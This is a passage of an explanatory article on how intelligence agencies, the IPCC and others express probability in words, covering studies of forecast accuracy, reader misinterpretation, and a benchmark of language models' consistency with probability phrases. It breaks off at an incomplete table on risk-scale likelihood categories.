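The US government has sometimes tried using numbers. In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for the analyst's confidence in the sources, according to a paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff. The agency later dropped the experiment, and by 2015 it was telling its analysts that it did not condone percentages for likelihood, according to a memorandum quoted in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017).

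All US intelligence agencies now have a common scale, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. British analysts use a similar scale called the probability yardstick. The ranges below come from ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025):

| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
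|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
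| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

The American scale has hardly changed since 2015. Later amendments to the directive covered staff training and the official who handles complaints about analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still listed the 2015 directive in July 2026. According to the UK government, the British scale began in the Ministry of Defence's intelligence branch in the early 2000s, and an updated form later spread to other agencies. PHIA, the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, expects analysts who use probability wording outside the scale to explain what it means.

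#### Gaps and overlaps

Neighbouring bands on the American scale share an endpoint, so a probability of exactly 20 per cent is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". This matters little, since few analysts could justify choosing 20 per cent over 19 or 21.

The British bands leave gaps, so no term covers values such as 22 or 37 per cent. Most of the gaps disappear if analysts round to the nearest 5 per cent, as the "about" in the ranges suggests. The exception is 50 per cent, which is too high for "realistic possibility" and too low for "likely". A British analyst who thinks a ceasefire is as likely to hold as to fail must choose a term that is slightly too low or too high, or use words outside the scale.

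The two countries also use some of the same words differently. A 42 per cent chance of a coup is "unlikely" in an American report and a "realistic possibility" in a British one. The British phrase resembles the "serious possibility" that caused the trouble over Yugoslavia, although it now has a published range, which helps only if readers know and apply it. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people understood the official word lists of the time less well than lists based on research into how people use the words.

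Even a well-understood word can be too coarse to compare with a numeric limit. If an ambassador will evacuate the embassy when the chance of an attack within a month is above 30 per cent, "unlikely" doesn't settle whether to evacuate under either scale, though the ambassador can at least see from the narrower British band that the decision is close. For a limit far below 1 per cent, neither scale would help, because each either puts all such small chances in its lowest band or leaves them out.

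The official scale may also have little influence on what analysts write. In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a former US analyst recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited used the scale. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that analysts can keep using probability words loosely for years after a scale is defined.

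### Confidence as a separate statement

Both governments ask analysts to distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the estimate. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. An analyst who has heard a single rumour might also give a 50 per cent chance that a foreign leader is seriously ill, but with low confidence, because one good medical source could change the estimate completely. An official who reads that confidence is low may decide to wait for more information.

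British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also explain what limits their confidence and, where they can, how to improve it. ODNI also expects analysts to explain the basis of their uncertainty. It forbids them from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so an American analyst might write: "An attack is likely. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one source."

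Many people confuse likelihood with confidence. The National Intelligence University blames this partly on the original 2007 directive, which required analysts to state their confidence without defining it. Agencies then developed their own criteria, all of which emphasised the quality of sources, but only some of which included the number of assumptions or the chance that an enemy was deceiving them. Analysts seemed to default to "moderate" in most reports. The 2015 rule that likelihood and confidence must be stated in separate sentences did not end the confusion.

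Confidence and probability depend on the same evidence. The National Intelligence University says it is nonsensical for an analyst to judge that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but have low confidence in that judgement, because weak evidence can't normally justify near-certainty. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, found that analysts and decision makers often struggle to define confidence.

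Some intelligence reports state a level of confidence instead of a probability. The US agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election included a scale of 14 probability terms but used none of them in its key judgements, as Friedman and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader couldn't tell whether the National Security Agency thought this less likely than the other agencies did, or just as likely but supported by weaker evidence.

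### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Agencies rarely record the number behind a probability word, so it is hard to tell from their reports how much information is lost by using words. Friedman and colleagues took forecasts that people had made in numbers and converted them into the bands of several verbal scales. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. The data included 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date.

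#### How the test worked

The researchers first scored each forecast with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 100 per cent if the event happens and zero if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.4² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't.

Next, the researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band. They tried four schemes:

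- the seven bands of the 2015 American scale
- seven equal bands, as in an older American scale
- three bands, to represent low, moderate and high confidence
- two bands, to represent phrases such as "we judge", which suggest only that something is more likely than not.

Finally, they calculated how much the rounding changed a group's average score on each question. If the average rose from 0.160 to 0.200, they counted a 25 per cent loss in accuracy. They treated the 380 questions as their sample, not the 888,328 forecasts, because forecasts on the same question are not independent.

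#### Why coarse bands cost more

Suppose a forecaster is well calibrated, which means that events they call 60 per cent likely happen 60 per cent of the time. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports m, the expected Brier score is:

p × (1 − m)² + (1 − p) × m² = p × (1 − p) + (m − p)²

The first term on the right is unavoidable, because the event is uncertain. The second is the cost of rounding, which grows with the square of the distance from p to m. These are the costs for forecasts of 60 and 2 per cent:

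| Scheme | 60% becomes | Rise in expected score | 2% becomes | Rise in expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 American scale | 67.5% | 2.3% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Seven equal bands | 64.3% | 0.8% | 7.1% | 13.5% |
| Three bands | 50% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 110% |
| Two bands | 75% | 9.4% | 25% | 270% |

The 2015 scale has narrow bands at each end, so it changes a forecast of 2 per cent very little. A scheme with only two bands turns the same forecast into 25 per cent. People who can often tell that an event is almost certain or almost impossible can therefore lose the most accuracy from coarse wording.

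#### How much accuracy was lost

The average losses in the tournament data followed this pattern:

| Group | Original score | 2015 American scale | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
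| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2 per cent of performers each year. A few questions inflate their average loss, but the median was still 1.7 per cent on the 2015 scale and 141.7 per cent with two bands. Their scores were also small to begin with, so a small absolute increase can be a large percentage. If a superforecaster gives 1 per cent to something that doesn't happen, rounding the forecast to 7.1 per cent multiplies the score by about 50 but adds only 0.005 to it. That rounding would matter little to someone betting on a by-election but a great deal to someone deciding whether to move a population out of range of a missile.

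Most forecasters lose very little accuracy by using the seven American terms, if everyone uses them as defined. The case against substituting "we judge" and "high confidence" for a probability is much stronger. Reducing forecasts to two bands raised error scores by almost half among trained people working in groups, who are probably the closest match to professional analysts.

The researchers also found that education, numeracy and thinking style had little to do with how much accuracy a person's forecasts lost from rounding. Skill, effort and training in probability mattered more. The tournament's training took about an hour.

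These figures exclude errors from misunderstanding, because the researchers always replaced a band with its midpoint. Someone who reads "likely" as 90 per cent will make a larger error than the rounding did. The test is also limited because nobody randomly assigned forecasters to use words or numbers. The forecasters were volunteers who made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, so the results may not hold for forecasts several years ahead.

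### Do numbers make officials overconfident?

A common objection to numbers is that readers will trust them too much. The US National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates, wrote in 2007 that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". The UK government gives a similar reason for its yardstick, saying that most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, so a figure like 55 per cent could seem too precise.

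In a 2017 paper, Friedman and colleagues tested whether numbers create an illusion of rigour. They asked 407 officials at two military colleges, most of them American officers around the rank of colonel, to read about fictional operations and rate their support on a seven-point scale. In one story, commandos might rescue hostages from a suspected hideout. Some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be there, and others that the chance was 65 per cent. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, the officials given the percentage should have been more willing to act and less interested in waiting for more information.

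The opposite happened among the 199 officials at one college, who read only this story:

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the rescue | 5.33 | 4.52 |
| Support for waiting for more information | 3.14 | 4.11 |

The 208 officials at the other college also read about a drone strike and about aid to a foreign government's security forces. The researchers varied how promising each operation looked, which made nine versions. Numbers clearly reduced support in only one, the same version of the rescue that the first college had read. On average, support fell by 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. In a parallel test on 1,458 members of the public, support fell more clearly, by 0.45 points.

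This is good evidence against the fear that numbers make officials reckless, but weaker evidence that numbers make them cautious in general. Some officials may have read "likely" as meaning more than 65 per cent, in which case the number only corrected a misreading. Caution is also not always better, since waiting for more information could have been the worse choice if the hostages would have died within a day.

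### Do numbers make analysts overconfident?

Using numbers might also distort the writer's own judgement. Some scholars argue that analysts naturally think about uncertainty in words, so giving a percentage is like working in a second language. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the 208 officials and 1,561 members of the public 35 questions about foreign affairs, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. People answered with either percentages or the seven verbal terms. To compare the two fairly, the researchers converted every answer to the average percentage for the matching term before scoring it.

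This time the evidence partly supported using words. People who gave percentages expressed more certainty than their knowledge justified, especially those who were worst at the task. The researchers had suggested that this might happen because someone who is fairly sure may start from 100 per cent and come down to 95, while someone who chooses "very likely" is using a term that extends down to 80.

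If events that a forecaster rates at 98 per cent happen only 90 per cent of the time, rounding the forecast to 92.9 per cent, the middle of the top band in the scheme with seven equal bands, brings it closer to the actual frequency. In the tournament data, rounding the most extreme forecasts in this way slightly improved the median score for forecasters as a whole but worsened the average. Superforecasters' extreme forecasts became less accurate on both measures.

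Training may be a better remedy than vague words, because vague words also make skilled forecasters' estimates less precise. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

Numbers also make it easier to learn from mistakes. An analyst who wrote that a coup was "a distinct possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens. If analysts wrote "20 per cent" instead, a supervisor could collect 100 such forecasts and check whether about 20 came true. These checks could tempt analysts to move their estimates towards 50 per cent to avoid blame, but in the experiment their estimates were too far from 50 per cent.

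### Is the evidence good enough for a number?

Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. He thinks analysts rely on gut feeling in both cases. The Cipher Brief's contributor similarly doubts that anyone can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and would replace the seven American bands with four broader ones.

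The tournament data test Lowenthal's doubt fairly directly. Both of his probabilities fall in the 57 to 71 per cent band of the scheme with seven equal bands. Friedman and colleagues found that rounding every forecast in that band to its midpoint made the average score 2.3 per cent worse for all forecasters and 7.0 per cent worse for superforecasters. The differences within the band were therefore more than noise, even though they came from subjective judgement. The effect is small for ordinary forecasters, so Lowenthal's doubt has some basis.

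A number can be more useful than a category even if it is off by more than five points. If an analyst's best guess is 60 per cent and the truth is 66, the guess is off by six points, while the midpoint of a band from 50 to 100 is off by nine. When the forecasters in the tournament could choose any percentage, about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five. This suggests that most were comfortable with more than seven levels of probability, though few wanted 101.

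Friedman and colleagues cite a 2014 study of working analysts by Mandel and Barnes, which found that geopolitical forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports were surprisingly well calibrated. This is some evidence against the idea that professional judgement is too weak to express as a probability, though good calibration alone doesn't prove that forecasts are useful. If half of all the events in question happen, an analyst who always says 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events are more likely.

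The argument for vague words is harder to rebut when the question is vague or distant. The tournament used only questions that a judge could settle during the study, so it provides no evidence that a number would be informative for a question such as whether a country will be hostile in 20 years. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of some uncertain matters.

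Like numbers, the words on the official scales can imply more precision than the evidence supports. An American analyst who calls an event "unlikely" is claiming a probability between 20 and 45 per cent. If the evidence can't support a figure of 30 per cent, it may not support that range either. The analyst could give a wider range, such as 5 to 60 per cent, and explain what it depends on. If even that would be a guess, the analyst could follow Kent's rule and write that the event is possible, without giving any odds.

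Readers may remember a number and forget the explanation. Kent's office once had to estimate how a country might divide nuclear material it did not yet have among weapons that did not yet exist. The staff printed a warning in red across the tables, in case someone separated the figures from the caveats in the text. Readers can also separate a phrase such as "almost certain" from its caveats.

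## Do writers and readers attach the same probability to the same word?

Writers and readers often attach different probabilities to the same word. On average, readers put probability words in the right order, but the numbers they give for any one word vary widely and often fall outside its official range. Many more readers give numbers within that range when it is printed beside the word. A lookup table elsewhere in the document helps much less, partly because about half of readers never open it. Friedman and colleagues' tests on tournament forecasts did not count this kind of error.

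### How researchers measure the meaning of a word

The simplest way to find out what probability people attach to a word is to ask them for the single number that best matches it. Researchers often also ask for the lowest and highest probabilities the word could mean, because one number doesn't show how vague the word is to the person answering.

In a fuller method, people rate how well "unlikely" describes 5 per cent, 10 per cent and so on, from 0 for no fit to 1 for a perfect fit. Psychologists call the resulting curve a membership function. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, built simpler curves from each person's lowest, best and highest numbers for a word. If someone thinks "unlikely" means 20 per cent but could be anything from 10 to 40, the curve rises from 0 at 10 per cent to 1 at 20, then falls back to 0 at 40. On this curve, 30 per cent fits half as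 well as 20. They averaged many people's curves and put the boundary between two neighbouring words at the number that fits both equally well.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as agreement with an official scale. Suppose a scale defines "very unlikely" as 5–20 per cent, and a reader gives a best number of 10 and a range of 1–15. The best number agrees completely because it falls inside the official range. Wintle and colleagues also compare the ranges, which share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53 per cent. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, instead measure the share of the reader's range that lies inside the official one, which is 10 points out of 14, or 71 per cent. Under their measure, a reader doesn't score lower for being more precise than the scale.

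### The NATO officers

An early and much-repeated study asked 23 NATO officers, from squadron leader to lieutenant general, to assign probabilities to sentences such as "It is highly likely that…". The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* traces the study to a handbook on decision analysis that Scott Barclay and colleagues wrote for the US Department of Defense. *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018) credits Sherman Kent instead. By its account, the officers were used to reading intelligence reports and agreed about some words, but their probabilities for others were "all over the place".

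Twenty-three people are too few to establish the meaning of any word, but the mixed pattern matches Wark's larger survey of analysts and policy officers. That survey, which the CIA published, also found a gap between writers and readers, with the policy officers consistently giving lower probabilities than the analysts.

Much of the spread comes from differences between people. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that one person may always take "likely" to mean at least 50 per cent and another at least 75 per cent. It adds that some researchers doubt individuals are so consistent, because the setting can change how a person reads a word.

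### The climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, gives its authors seven phrases:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Above 99% |
| Very likely | Above 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% |
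| Exceptionally unlikely | Below 1% |

Unlike the bands of the American intelligence scale, these ranges are nested, so an author who puts a finding at 95 per cent can correctly call it "likely" or "very likely". The panel's "likely" extends to 100 per cent, but readers may reasonably assume that it stops at 90, where "very likely" begins.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) write in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* that the panel chose words over numbers because some of the events are hard to define and experts' probabilities for them may differ considerably. Scientists who disagree about a probability can still agree on a vague phrase.

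#### The 2009 experiment

Budescu and colleagues tested how 223 volunteers from a university community read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, people moved a slider to show the probability they thought the authors intended, and then the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant. One group saw only the words, and another could also open the official table at any time. Two more groups saw a numeric range beside each phrase, either the official range or a narrower one within it.

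| Phrase | Official range | Median, no range in the sentence | Median, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no numerical range, readers' median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of readers put "very likely" below 70 per cent. One sentence used that phrase to say that late twentieth-century temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere were the highest of the past 500 years, and Budescu and colleagues doubt that its authors meant such a low figure. If they are right, the phrase caused more disagreement among readers than it hid among scientists.

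Readers' ranges matched the scale even less well. Only 3 per cent of those who saw just the words gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90 per cent, compared with 6 per cent of those who had access to the table. This test is strict, since a reader who answered 88–99 per cent would fail it. A looser test is whether the reader's best estimate fell in the official range, and 47 per cent of answers passed it without printed ranges and 59 per cent with them.

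Readers also gave narrower ranges when the text gave them a narrower one. People who read "very likely" with a range five percentage points wide beside it gave ranges 11 points wide on average, compared with 23 points for people who saw the official range. Budescu and colleagues recommend that authors keep the seven phrases but print a range each time and narrow it where the evidence allows, for example "likely (80–90%)".

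Some of the misreading may come from double negatives in the test sentences. To get enough examples of the low-probability phrases, the researchers rewrote four of the panel's statements, which produced sentences such as "It is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". A reader who loses track of the second negative would answer with a high number and raise the results for "unlikely". This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers found no systematic difference between sentences with the same phrase, and two of the three "very unlikely" sentences had no double negative.

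#### Twenty-four countries

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger study that Budescu and three colleagues published in 2014. They collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from the panel's reports, again with the phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Half of the design resembled the published reports, with the table available through a link. In the other half, each phrase had its numerical range beside it.

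In every sample, people's numbers were closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. Most participants read "very likely" as around 70 per cent, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Wintle and colleagues report that, overall, 27 per cent of interpretations matched the official ranges when people had only the link, and 40 per cent when they saw the range in the sentence. Fordham University adds that the rate doubled for the most extreme phrases.

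Forty per cent is still low, given that these readers could see the answer. The 2014 team attributed part of the remaining gap to motivated reasoning, in which people who doubt the science read less certainty into it. Budescu and colleagues found no consistent link between readers' attitudes and their interpretations in 2009, but the same group found one in later surveys.

Two of the panel's authors disagreed about how to respond to the results. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote Shreekant Gupta, who led a chapter on risk and uncertainty, saying that the panel would do well to study them carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason for change, because delegates from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and none had raised a serious objection. But people who misunderstand a word in different ways have no reason to object, and Kent's board also approved its estimate on Yugoslavia without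 objection.

### Is the reader wrong, or the scale?

The drift towards 50 per cent depends partly on where an organisation sets the boundaries of each phrase. Wintle and colleagues tested the American intelligence scale on 924 members of the public, mostly Australian. Even when people saw the phrases without numbers, 59 per cent of their best estimates fell in the official range. On average, they read "likely" as 73 per cent and "unlikely" as 29 per cent, both further from 50 per cent than the midpoints of the official ranges (55–80 and 20–45). Estimates drifted towards 50 per cent only for the phrases at the far ends of the scale.

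A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 85 per cent therefore interprets the phrase correctly in an American intelligence report but not in a climate report. An organisation could fit its ranges to the way readers already interpret the phrases, instead of trying to change their interpretations. Ho and colleagues tried this with data from the 24-country study. They used American answers to set new boundaries between the four phrases, then tested them on readers in Australia and Britain. With no training for the readers, about 40 per cent of interpretations matched the new ranges, compared with 26 per cent for the climate panel's ranges.

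The natural range for "very likely" is wider and less extreme than the panel's, so if a scientist who is 97 per cent sure used the phrase, more readers would understand it but they would learn less from it. Wintle and colleagues suggest that organisations may need to reserve some words for the most extreme probabilities.

A simpler fix is to print both ends of each range. Wintle and colleagues cite experiments by Harris and others in which readers' interpretations shifted less towards the middle when a scale defined "unlikely" as "0–33%" instead of "<33%".

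### Severity

Readers can attach different probabilities to the same word depending on the harm it describes. Suppose a leaflet says that a drug "rarely" causes headaches and "rarely" causes blindness. Readers may pick a lower number for blindness because they know it is less common. Or they may pick a higher one because they assume the writer would hardly mention it otherwise, or because it frightens them.

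In experiments published in 2011, Harris and Corner separated these influences by changing how bad an outcome was without changing how common it seemed. People interpreted the same expression as meaning a higher probability when the outcome was severe than when it was more neutral.

Other evidence is harder to interpret. In the 2009 climate experiment, people assigned "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about the most extreme hot nights and cold days than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues attribute this to the vagueness of "most extreme", but accept that severity or some other difference between the events could have contributed.

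In a risk matrix, the effect would lead readers to count severity twice. If a team writes "unlikely" for both a sprained ankle and a death, and readers take the death to be more probable because it is worse, they have already allowed for severity before they look at the severity column.

### Direction

"There is a small chance that the dam will fail" and "It is unlikely that the dam will fail" could both mean 10 per cent. The first sentence makes a reader think of how the dam might fail, and the second of why it probably won't. Psychologists call this property of a phrase its directionality.

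Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people read that there was "some possibility" that a medical treatment would help, and others read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would. A control group gave the two phrases the same numeric probability, yet almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment after reading "some possibility". The choice of phrase therefore conveyed a recommendation as well as an estimate. This is awkward for an intelligence analyst, who is supposed to stay neutral about policy, and for a safety engineer whose manager decides whether to accept a risk.

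*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025) points out that the official scales of the IPCC, NATO and the European food safety agency all require negative phrases, such as "unlikely", for low probabilities. It suggests that this wording may lead readers to doubt the evidence behind a climate finding and the agreement among scientists. A panel that reports a 10 per cent chance of a disaster may want people to prepare for it, but calling the disaster "very unlikely" could discourage them, even if they know what range of probabilities the phrase covers.

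Readers also agree less about negative phrases than about positive ones. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of people's best numbers was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and about 13 for "likely" and "very likely". One possible reason is that people notice when a likely event happens but seldom notice when an unlikely one doesn't.

The European food safety agency's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that people often associate "unlikely" with outcomes that have no chance of occurring. For example, when asked for an "improbable" exam grade, they choose one that no student has received over one that a few students have.

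### Translation

International bodies also have to translate their scales, and a phrase's dictionary equivalent may not cover the same probabilities. *Lost in translation?* (2013) compared how members of the public in Britain and China interpreted the climate panel's phrases. British readings differed somewhat from the official ranges, while Chinese readings differed much more and varied more from person to person.

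A comparison of two countries can't separate the effect of the words from other differences between their readers, such as how they regard official reports. The 24-country study partly addresses this problem. Budescu reports that printing the ranges made the phrases' meanings more similar across languages. That result would be less likely if the differences came only from attitudes to climate science, because the ranges changed only what readers knew about the phrases.

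### Words, numbers or both?

Several experiments compared ways of presenting the same official scale. These are the percentages of best estimates that fell in the official range:

| Experiment | Words only | Words, with a table elsewhere | Range beside the word | Range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US survey, 2012 (climate scale) | 21% | 19% | 30% | – |
| 24 countries, 2014 (climate scale) | – | 27% | 40% | – |
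| Wintle and colleagues (US intelligence scale) | 59% | 64% | 82% | – |
| Mandel and Irwin (NATO scale) | – | 40% | 69% | 69% |

The rows are hard to compare because an estimate is more likely to fall within a wide band than a narrow one. Within each row, though, clearly more estimates fall within the band when the range appears beside the word than when readers are given the table.

#### Why the table fails

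The table fails partly because people don't look at it. In the 24-country study, participants clicked the link to it about one time in eight. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, 47 per cent of those with a link used it, and those who did used it for about two sentences out of eight. The researchers also tried a tooltip, a small box that shows the range when a reader moves the mouse over the word. People who used the tooltip did so more often, for four or five sentences out of eight, but just under half used it.

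Even among people who used the link to the table at least once, the overlap between their ranges and the official ones was only 44 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for words alone and 66 per cent for ranges in brackets. This comparison probably overstates the table's benefit, because people who choose to open it may be more careful readers anyway.

#### Removing the words

Mandel and Irwin added the missing test of numbers without words, using answers from 1,202 Canadians and Americans. Participants first saw NATO's scale, in which "unlikely" means 10–40 per cent and "likely" means 60–90 per cent. They then read a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, which described an outcome as "likely", "likely (namely, there is a 60%–90% chance)" or having a "60%–90% chance", with matching versions for "unlikely". The range alone produced as much agreement as the range with the word.

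Participants who saw only the words gave median answers close to 50 per cent for both "likely" and "unlikely". Of these participants, 37 per cent answered between 49 and 51, compared with 9 per cent of those who saw both the word and the range and 6 per cent of those who saw only the range. About one in ten of those who saw only words gave 50 per cent as their lowest, best and highest number. Mandel and Irwin suggest that such people can't easily connect the word with any number. The story may have increased the number of answers near 50, because the forecast was that half of the civilians would survive or die, and some participants may have repeated the only quantity in it. The range formats still led to better agreement after the researchers excluded everyone who had answered near 50.

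Nearly a third of the people who saw the range still gave a number outside it. Many of these errors probably came from inattention or trouble with the sliders rather than from the probability words, since about 19 per cent of all participants gave a best estimate below their own lowest value or above their own highest. Experiments like this one therefore somewhat overstate how much careful readers misunderstand a report.

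Mandel and Irwin also gave some participants a version of the NATO table without numbers, like the likelihood axis of a purely verbal risk matrix. Removing the numbers did not significantly change people's best estimates, and it reduced the overlap of their ranges from 40 to 33 per cent, so defining the words in an appendix helps only a little.

#### Reasons to keep the word, and reasons to drop it

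Adding a word to a number can weaken the number's effect. In a study by Knapp and colleagues, cited by Mandel and Irwin, some people read about a cancer treatment's side effects with the word "common" and the phrase "up to 1 in 10", while others read only "up to 1 in 10". Both groups overestimated the risk, but those who saw the word overestimated it much more.

The order of the word and the number may also matter. The food safety guidance describes an experiment by Jenkins and others that compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". People chose an outcome that fitted the phrase. When "unlikely" appeared alone or first, they tended to choose outcomes at the extreme end of the possible range or beyond it. When the number came first, this tendency disappeared, and their errors fell about evenly on both sides of the correct answer. An organisation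 that wants to keep its vocabulary could therefore write "20% chance (unlikely)" instead of the usual "unlikely (20% chance)".

A forecaster may also keep more trust by giving a number. *When unlikely outcomes occur* reports that an unlikely event damaged people's opinion of a forecaster least if the forecast had been numeric, whether a single figure or a range. Many analysts, however, fear that a figure will make them look foolish when they are wrong.

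Mandel and Irwin note that people who communicate a probability tend to prefer words, while those who receive it prefer numbers. A Canadian intelligence unit overcame its staff's reluctance to use numbers between 2004 and 2011, when its reports included phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, staff at first resisted numbers, especially percentages, which they thought would look like scientific measurements. They later got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgements behind them.

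### Language models

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, now write many of the sentences where people read these words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign numbers to 11 expressions, ten times each. They compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled from 20 studies of people.

The models' estimates were close to the human averages and put the expressions in the same order. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 per cent for the models and about 37 per cent for people. The human average is a poor guide, because some people take "possible" to mean nearly zero and others take it to mean nearly 50 per cent. The models' estimates also varied more for "possible" than for any other expression.

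Except at fixed points such as "impossible" and "even chance", the models gave somewhat higher numbers than people did. The gap seemed about two percentage points larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but Petridis and colleagues treat this difference as only suggestive. The models' numbers were also more symmetrical. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their probabilities would add up to 100%. The models' averages added up to about 96% and people's to 85%.

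#### From number to word and back

A language model might interpret probability words sensibly but use them inconsistently when it writes. Petridis and colleagues tested this by asking a model for a phrase to match a random number from 0 to 100. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number the phrase meant. If a model turned 30 into "unlikely" and "unlikely" into 20, its error was 10 points.

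Some error is unavoidable because a model has a limited number of phrases. If its answers take k evenly spaced values, each covers a band 100/k points wide, and the average distance from the middle of a band is a quarter of its width, or 25/k points. A model that always answered 50, whatever the question, would have an average error of 25 points.

| Model | Different values used | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
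|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

The larger models were quite consistent, while four small ones did worse than always answering 50 would have. Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers steadier, but it caused errors in some models. GPT-5.4 nano once gave 90 per cent for "impossible" after reasoning about it. Another small model gave 1 per cent for "almost certain" because it had estimated the probability of the question's text.

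These tests used single expressions without context and one fixed wording for each question, but context affects the numbers that models give. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and others, who found that when models estimated a speaker's confidence, they gave the same expression, such as "likely", a higher number if it came with a statement that the model treated as true. People do this too, but much less. A model that summarises an expert's risk assessment could therefore shift the expert's probabilities towards its own.

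Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient who reads "side effects are unlikely" in a model's answer may infer a lower probability than the model would assign to the word. The average gap in their data is small compared with the differences between human readers, whose numbers for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of 21 points in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues. The gap could still matter if one model writes for millions of people, because averaging over readers partly cancels the differences between them but not a bias in the model's vocabulary.

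## Can these scales show a tiny chance of an extreme harm?

Most of these scales can't show a tiny chance of an extreme harm. The likelihood axis usually has a single category for everything below a few per cent, or below a fraction of 1 per cent, and the severity axis usually has one for all harm above a certain amount. A hazard with a tiny chance of killing everyone therefore falls in the lowest likelihood category and the highest severity category, where it shares a cell with far smaller hazards. Astronomers faced this problem with asteroids and developed two scales, one with categories and one with a formula. In early 2025 they applied both to an asteroid that briefly seemed to have a 3 per cent chance of hitting Earth.

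### Where the likelihood axis ends

Numeric tolerances for fatal accidents can be as low as one in a million or one in a billion. The lowest category on most scales covers much larger probabilities:

| Scale | Lowest category | Top of the category, compared with one in a million |
|---|---|---|
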